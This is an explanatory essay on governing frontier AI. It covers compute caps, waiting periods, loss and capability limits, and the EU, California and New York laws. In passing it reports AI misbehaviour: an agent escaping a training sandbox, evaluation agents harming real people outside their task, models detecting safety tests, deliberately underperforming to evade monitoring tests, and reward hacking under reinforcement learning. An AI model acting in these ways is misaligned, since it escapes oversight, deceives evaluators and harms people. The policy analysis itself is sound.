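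Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could accelerate other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

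The gap between public and private accounts had already mattered once. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

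Google DeepMind gave a very different account in October 2026, Decrypt reported. It said AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. It found no significant speed-up, and attributed the above-trend score of a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and investment. By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

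### What companies could measure

These accounts are hard to compare because each company chooses its own measure. Chan and colleagues propose that companies all track the same metrics over time. The easiest to collect are the number of researchers, the share of research spending that goes to compute, and how a company divides its compute among activities. If AI is replacing researchers, headcount should fall and internal AI agents should use a larger share of the company's compute. Time-tracking software could show how the remaining staff spend their time, though it raises privacy concerns.

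Other measures would show whether oversight is keeping up. A company could list what its AI agents may do without human approval, count their attempts to subvert research, and review past work to count the faults its checks missed. It could also tell a model to sabotage an experiment in a test environment and record how often its monitoring systems noticed. Some of these figures are more informative together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while faults in its work become more common, the company has good reason to worry.

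Several of these figures are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. These totals would show the trend, but a government could not use them to enforce a limit on any one company.

### The employees' letter

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments to be able to slow down, a more modest request than an immediate halt. Anthropic had made a similar appeal in June, calling for a verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause frontier development worldwide.

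About a week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *How to pace the US frontier* with options that the United States could adopt alone. The simplest was a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Another would reserve, for example, 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for everything else. The government could also let companies use only older models for research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

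In principle, they most liked the option of setting a maximum level of risk, such as a 1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, with outside experts assessing each company. They accepted that this would take longer to prepare and depend on subjective judgements. The example is also less strict than it sounds, since 1 per cent a month adds up to about 11 per cent a year.

### Reporting and capping research compute

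By November the group had settled on a more basic starting point. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes starting with a verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), an audited report of how a company divides its compute among research, safety work and customers.

The company would log every job on its chips, recording details such as the user, the type of chip, the model and the hours used. It would convert the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and employees would then sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals. Independent auditors would check the sorting and look for chips the company had left out.

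A cap on research compute would then limit one of the categories. Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that moves most of its research compute to other uses.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Automatic checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

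The columns add up to slightly less than 100 per cent, probably because the company also trains on some of its customers' conversations and counts these separately. Capabilities research includes training better models, running experiments, preparing data and running the AI agents that help with these tasks.

If the company had the equivalent of a million H100s, capabilities research would fall from 640,000 chips to 190,000, a cut of about 70 per cent. About 320,000 of the freed chips would go to customers, where they could earn the company money. Safety and other research would get nearly three times as much compute as before.

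Because the cap applies to a share of compute, it allows more chips for capabilities research as the company grows. If the company tripled its chips every year, capabilities research would have as many chips as it had before the cap within about 13 months. The company could also raise its allowance by renting extra chips to serve customers, even at a loss.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. This large effect depends on strong assumptions, namely that the explosion is close and that the leading companies comply from the start, without hiding chips. On timing, members of the AI Futures Project give median dates between May and late 2027 for an AI that matches the best human researchers at AI research.

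The estimate also depends on how much research slows down when it loses compute. A fall from 64 to 15 per cent removes about three quarters of that compute. If the speed of research were proportional to compute, it would also fall by about three quarters. If it varied with the square root of compute, because companies would drop their least useful experiments first, it would fall by only about half.

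Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement.

### Making new models wait

The other main mechanism is a delay before a company may use a new model for its own research. The company can sell access to the model immediately, but its researchers have to keep using an older one.

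A fixed delay has more effect as research speeds up. If a new generation of models takes a year to develop, a three-month wait makes the cycle at most a quarter longer. If a generation takes one month, the same wait could make the cycle four times as long. The effect would be smaller in practice, because the older models continue to do research in the meantime. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues for combining a cap with a delay because a cap slows research immediately, while a delay has most of its effect after AI has taken over the research.

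A delay requires much the same records as a cap. Auditors have to know that no job inside the company is using the new model for research, and that the company is not collecting research from the version it sells to customers or using a rival's new model instead. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) recommends setting up VCAD first because a company with unmonitored chips can evade almost any limit on research.

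Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports a narrower form of pacing. In September 2026 he warned that AI models were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors, and urged developers to slow down. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, describes recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. It ranges from models writing code to filter data, as they have done for years, to a model building its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks no company should allow the latter.

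To keep companies away from that extreme, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Amodei would also require risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. But Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

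In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the waiting period but thinks it is too short. The table compares the group's estimates for several measures.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
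| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
| 15 per cent cap from January 2027 | about a year for an intelligence explosion |

All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project's own modelling, and Lifland says the uncertainty about the waiting periods is high. The estimate for a wait of 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significant ones.

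The two sides differ mainly over how close researchers are to knowing how to align a superintelligence. Lifland does not think they are just a year or two away, and so wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international deal for many years of slower progress. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and hardly mentions international coordination. A few extra months could be valuable if Amodei is right about the science, but if Lifland is right, they would make little difference unless governments used them to agree on a longer slowdown.

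### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which contains both limits. Its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project (Data Governance Signal, *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*). Legislators will begin work in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), so the text may still change substantially.

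The two limits would apply to any developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. From 1 April 2027, such a developer could use no more than a fixed percentage of its compute for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and running AI agents.

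The delay would start on the same day and cover every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For a fixed period after the last change to a model's weights, the developer could train it further, evaluate it, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security. The developer could not use the model to automate frontier research or use the model's output to materially improve its designs or training methods. Each update to the weights would restart the period. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the delay.

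Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, their use of compute and what employees say about how much AI helps them. From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of compute for safety. A developer that broke the rules could face daily fines of up to $1 million for each violation, or up to a percentage of its worldwide revenue if that is more. The bill leaves this percentage blank too.

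Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, but they list serious weaknesses. Independent verification of the reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Each developer could choose its own method of counting operations, and would naturally choose the one that made its research share look smallest. A startup could use a large developer's newest model for research without any delay, and the developer might then obtain the results.

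Their greatest concern is the exemption for smaller models. A company could do its research with a new model trained on slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP, which they think could probably outperform the older, larger models allowed under a delay of several months. Other estimates make this less certain. Frontier runs in 2026 use about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 30 times as much. If methods improve threefold each year, as MIRI assumed, a small model would need about three years to match one that size. The loophole is therefore serious only if methods now improve much faster, or if small models catch up more quickly at research than at other tasks.

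In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill but would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the bills California lawmakers introduced that day include a stricter proposal, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

### Safety research, stored-up progress and small gains

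A cap on capabilities research requires distinguishing it from safety research, and nobody has a precise way to do that. For example, a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and better at mathematics. Larsen and Dean would count a job as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, whatever else it does. This would make it harder for companies to hide capability work under another name, but it would also count some valuable safety research toward the cap.

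In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a way to avoid drawing a boundary between safety and capabilities research. Companies would have to publish all the code and results from the compute they reserved for safety, with limited exceptions. A company would gain little from doing capabilities research with that compute, because its competitors could read the results. However, any useful capabilities method published this way would be available to everyone, including developers outside the cap.

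Progress can also accumulate while a limit is in force. If a government delays a large training run but researchers go on improving their methods, the run will produce a bigger jump when it goes ahead. Meanwhile, someone could steal the unused methods. Lifland concludes that governments should slow the research itself as well as the training runs.

But chips also build up under a cap on research compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company could more than triple its research compute on the day the cap ended by taking chips away from customers. To avoid a sudden burst of progress, a government would have to raise the cap gradually.

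Sceptics may also doubt that AI is speeding up research enough to justify these limits. If Google DeepMind's October account was right, a cap would mostly take chips away from human researchers, and the public would wait longer for better medicines and software. METR thought the speed-up might be only 1.3 even at Anthropic. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. A government that waits for a large speed-up before preparing might have very little time left.

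This argument supports disclosure better than it supports an immediate cap. VCAD would show whether AI agents were taking over a growing share of research compute, without obliging any company to slow down. A cap would do far more harm than disclosure if the sceptics are right, and a regulator could not tell whether companies were obeying it without verified reports. SB 27 fits the argument badly because its cap would begin a year and a half before anyone had to verify the reports.

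## The case for limits set by measured capability

A cap on training or research compute restricts how much computing power a company can use to develop its models, but governments mainly worry about what the models can do. A model is dangerous if it can break into computer networks, help design a pathogen or carry out AI research without supervision. A limit could instead apply directly to these abilities, or to a measurement that predicts them.

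A limit set by measured capability could stay the same when training methods improve, whereas a FLOP threshold has to come down if researchers learn to train the same model with a third of the compute. It would also spare harmless projects that need a lot of chips. If the rule allowed more capable models once safeguards improved, companies would have a reason to improve their safeguards. Even MIRI's researchers, who drafted some of the strictest compute limits, would prefer to limit capabilities if anyone could predict them before training.

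Compute looked like a worse guide to capability after December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, revealed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that outsiders had assumed far more. The threshold in the revoked US executive order would not have covered those models.

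The difficulty is finding a measurement that a regulator can trust and can obtain early enough. OpenAI proposed one in November 2026.

### What pretraining loss measures

A language model reads text as tokens and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". An evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The evaluator does this for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results to get the pretraining loss. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss.

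Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Then

loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.77

perplexity = e^0.77 ≈ 2.2.

The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, for a loss of 0.51 and a perplexity of 1.7. Developers test on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, so that it cannot score well by memorising.

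In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that this number tracks something fundamental. Pachocki thinks most of the seemingly separate techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Prediction is mathematically equivalent to compression, because a computer needs fewer bits to store text it can predict. To predict the next line of a proof or a program well, a model has to learn some mathematics or programming.

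### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or another AI system read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Developers would also agree on common tests and ways to check each other's safety claims. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki does not say in his essay where the first limit should be or when it should start.

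Along with the proposal, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to under 0.8 for the newest models, equivalent to a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to about 2.2. Over that narrow range, OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and new results on open mathematical problems.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, developers would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the best existing model's loss, but at the later rate they would reach it in about four months.

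Some of the acceleration may come from the way OpenAI measured it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because recent models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. OpenAI admits its sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how its models split text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions these problems but doubts they explain the trend.

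On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made capability limits company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The company describes perplexity as its "closest approximation of model IQ", and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

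That condition could bind soon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

The statement leaves out most of what would make the limits a rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it does not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. These omissions matter because a company that expects its rivals to ignore a limit has a strong reason to ignore it too. OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

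### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the Claude models' loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

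The main drawback of using loss to measure capability is that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning (RL), the second stage of training. In RL, a model attempts problems, and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their combined benchmark scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

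| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough lower bound on capability but no upper bound. OpenAI's longer record fits this, since loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 could do far more.

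Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure. Under a limit, a developer would want its loss to look high, the opposite of what it wants from an ordinary benchmark. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but would find it harder to judge whether a company was gaming the measure if it switched to predicting several tokens at once, or added data that happened to make its model worse at the test text.

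Finally, a limit on loss could make training riskier. Companies would have a reason to pretrain smaller models and get more of their capability from RL. RL rewards whatever the grading system scores highly, so a model may learn to get high scores instead of doing what people wanted. More RL could therefore produce models that are just as capable but harder to trust.

### Why two companies' losses cannot be compared

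Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Even splitting the same text into different tokens can change the measured loss. Suppose two models each give the word "chocolate" a probability of 0.25. If the first treats it as one token, its loss on that word is 1.39. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, its average loss per token is 0.69, half as large, even though both models predict the word equally well.

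A fairly simple solution to this problem is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and test every model on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily put together a shared set of texts. The third party would have to keep the texts secret and replace them from time to time, since a model that had trained on them would have a misleadingly low loss.

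### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Reinforcement learning would let capability keep growing under a limit on loss. Vladimir Ivanov estimated how fast in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by fitting the Epoch Capabilities Index scores of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to their loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so capability at a fixed loss grew about 52 per cent as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. The result was about the same for code, web pages and other text, which partly answers Ord's concern about testing on code.

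If these results apply to the leading companies, a loss limit could at most roughly halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether they do. Companies that could no longer improve pre-training would put more people and chips into RL, which might speed up RL progress. But RL might stop producing gains if the underlying model never improved.

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project suspect that existing pretrained models are already good enough that RL alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build smarter systems without crossing the limit. They also expect better pre-training methods to accumulate unused, as they would if a government only delayed training runs. Lorica (2026) reports the same worry from Anthropic in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

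They prefer other ways to slow AI, but still favour a loss limit if an independent body judges compliance. A first standard would give companies something to amend, and the resulting delay would be useful unless faster progress afterwards cancelled it out. They would support the limit much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pre-training methods.

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed combining loss with other measurements and acknowledged that loss doesn't capture progress outside pre-training. The two disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about whether companies need common limits.

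### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan suggests using three measurements together:

- a score for the finished model, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it;
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Independent auditors would work inside the companies, since outsiders cannot otherwise test models that only employees use.

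The Epoch Capabilities Index would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a score based on nearly 40 benchmarks, so improving at one test would not move it much. But Epoch AI concedes that developers can optimise models for particular benchmarks, that benchmarks rarely capture the complexity of real work, and that estimates vary with how evaluators run the model. Companies' scores are also hard to compare, because Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores do not match the public scale. A limit that applied to all companies would need a common version of the index, just as a limit based on loss would need a common measure of loss.

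Companies could game limits on measured capability too. They would benefit from low benchmark scores, and could get them by training the model to underperform or by testing it without useful tools. Auditors would have to try to bring out the model's full ability themselves.

Loss has an important advantage over all three of Kaplan's measurements because developers can use scaling laws to forecast it before a training run starts, then check it during the run. Nobody can measure how well a model evades monitors until the model is nearly finished.

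### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses capability in terms of how long tasks take a person, which is easier to picture. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

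In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold each year. If a government had capped time horizons at 100 hours that November, developers would have reached the cap in about seven months at that rate.

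The same results show why capability is getting harder to measure. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Once a model can do nearly everything in a test, the test cannot measure what more it could do, and writing harder tasks takes time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by METR's Ajeya Cotra, describes an earlier example. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours.

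Long tasks are expensive to calibrate because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under test conditions, and the times for the rest were estimates. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. A legal limit anywhere in that range would have invited a dispute over whether the model had crossed it.

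The estimates also depend on the tasks and testing software. When METR changed both in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214. A 180-minute limit would have permitted GPT-5 before the update and prohibited it afterward, although the model had not changed.

Time horizons are less informative about work that has no checkable answer, such as choosing a research direction. RL works best where a computer can score the result, so coding and mathematics have improved fastest. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. A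 27-hour horizon could therefore make AI look closer to replacing researchers than it is. It could also understate what models can do on very well-specified projects. Cotra describes agents writing a web browser and a compiler, work that would take people weeks or months.

### Why a capability test may come too late

Barnett's argument against waiting for a finished model applies to any limit that depends on testing one. By the time a model fails the test, its weights exist and someone could copy them. Developers can test partly trained versions, but RL can add a lot of capability after an early test. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A test before public release would miss those risks.

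Tests can also cause harm. In August 2026, AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well outside the task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most evaluation work around the end of September, after restricting internet access and adding real-time monitoring. A law requiring every company to test for dangerous abilities would need rules for testing safely.

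Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI says its newer models can often do so (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). Unrealistic data or odd replies from a simulated tool can reveal the test. This is a particular problem for Kaplan's second measurement, because a model that aimed to evade monitoring would have a reason to fail a test of its ability to do so. A high score proves that a model has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the model deliberately underperformed or that the evaluators did not find the right prompt. Pretraining loss is less affected, since evaluators calculate it from ordinary text before most of the training that would teach a model to act strategically.

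Even with a perfect measurement, a government would not know where to put the limit. Nobody knows whether the danger begins at a loss of 0.75, an index score of 200 or a time horizon of 100 hours. Don't Worry About the Vase reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark about OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about this, because they think companies should slow down now, whatever the exact number. That answer will not satisfy a government that wants to restrict only dangerous models. Such a government would have to set the limit well below the level it feared and accept stopping some safe models.

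### Why inputs are even less direct evidence

Most of these objections apply at least as strongly to compute limits. Nobody knows how many FLOP make a model dangerous either. Compute indicates capability mainly through its effect on loss, so a compute limit depends on one more uncertain link than a loss limit. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that new laws relied on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at inference time. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is a much better basis for pacing than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

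Outsiders cannot yet check how much of the improvement in AI models comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training FLOP in place of dates, which would separate the two. Until companies publish such data, a regulator that sets its threshold by compute has to guess how quickly it is going out of date.

However, a regulator can count chips without asking a developer for anything, and can stop a training run before it produces a model. To verify loss, it needs the developer's model and an honest account of how the developer trained it. To verify capability, it also needs skilled evaluators and enough time for them to test the model. Kaplan's evidence supports using capability measurements to decide which models are too dangerous to use or develop further, but it does not show that a government could find those models,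 or reach them in time, without also monitoring chips.

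## The case for using precursors only to trigger reporting and testing

A government can combine compute and capability by using a crude signal such as training compute to choose which developers to examine, then basing its next steps on what it finds. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to report on its models, test them and explain its precautions, but could keep training. The main laws on frontier AI work roughly this way.

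### Why a filter suits weak evidence

The argument is that banning a harmless model does more damage than requiring its developer to report it. Suppose a threshold catches ten models, and nine of them are harmless. A reporting rule would take up some staff time at nine developers, while a ban would deprive the public of nine useful models. This is why Heim and Koessler would attach only light duties to crude signals. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* similarly recommends using compute to select models for closer scrutiny, and capability to decide which of them need extra safety measures.

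Regulators also know too little to write good prohibitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty about what the risks are and how large they are. They also argue that rules that apply only after a model has shown a dangerous ability would give developers a reason not to look for one. A compute or spending threshold avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the developer runs any tests.

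*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Unlike a list of banned techniques, a disclosure duty can stay the same when training methods change.

A compute filter is also easy to apply. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, points out that training one of the largest models costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so a rule for those models automatically exempts small developers. This works less well if the threshold is low. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ FLOP costs $70 million, which implies that a developer could reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for about $7 million, an amount many startups can afford.

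### The laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. As Heim and Koessler explain, it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". By the estimates given earlier, GPT-4 is above that threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is below it. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

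The provider of such a model has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. On the Act's original timetable, these duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine providers began a year later. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and can fine a provider that refuses.

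California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates.

California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, including its intended uses and restrictions on use, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines as risks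 of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. They also send the results of their risk assessments to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, as Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* reports.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Legislators reduced the cap from $10 million, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to incidents that cause actual harm, and made assessments of models used inside a company confidential.

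New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 that covered developers who had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a further clause on distillation, which means transferring a large model's abilities to a smaller one. The smaller model would also have counted as a frontier model if distilling it from one cost at least $5 million. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced these triggers with California's.

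The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. California generally allows 15 days. The RAISE Act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

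New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts, and to pay a share of the regulator's costs. A large developer without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, but the law gives the regulator no power to reject a statement because a model is unsafe.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
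|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | transparency reports, incident reports; for large developers, a safety framework and risk assessments | $1 million per violation | in force since January 2026 |
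| RAISE Act | same as SB 53 | much the same, plus a disclosure statement and a fee for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million | in force from January 2027 |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, while the maximum for a single violation in California is $1 million. The main penalty clauses in both state laws apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports but do not face these fines if they fail to.

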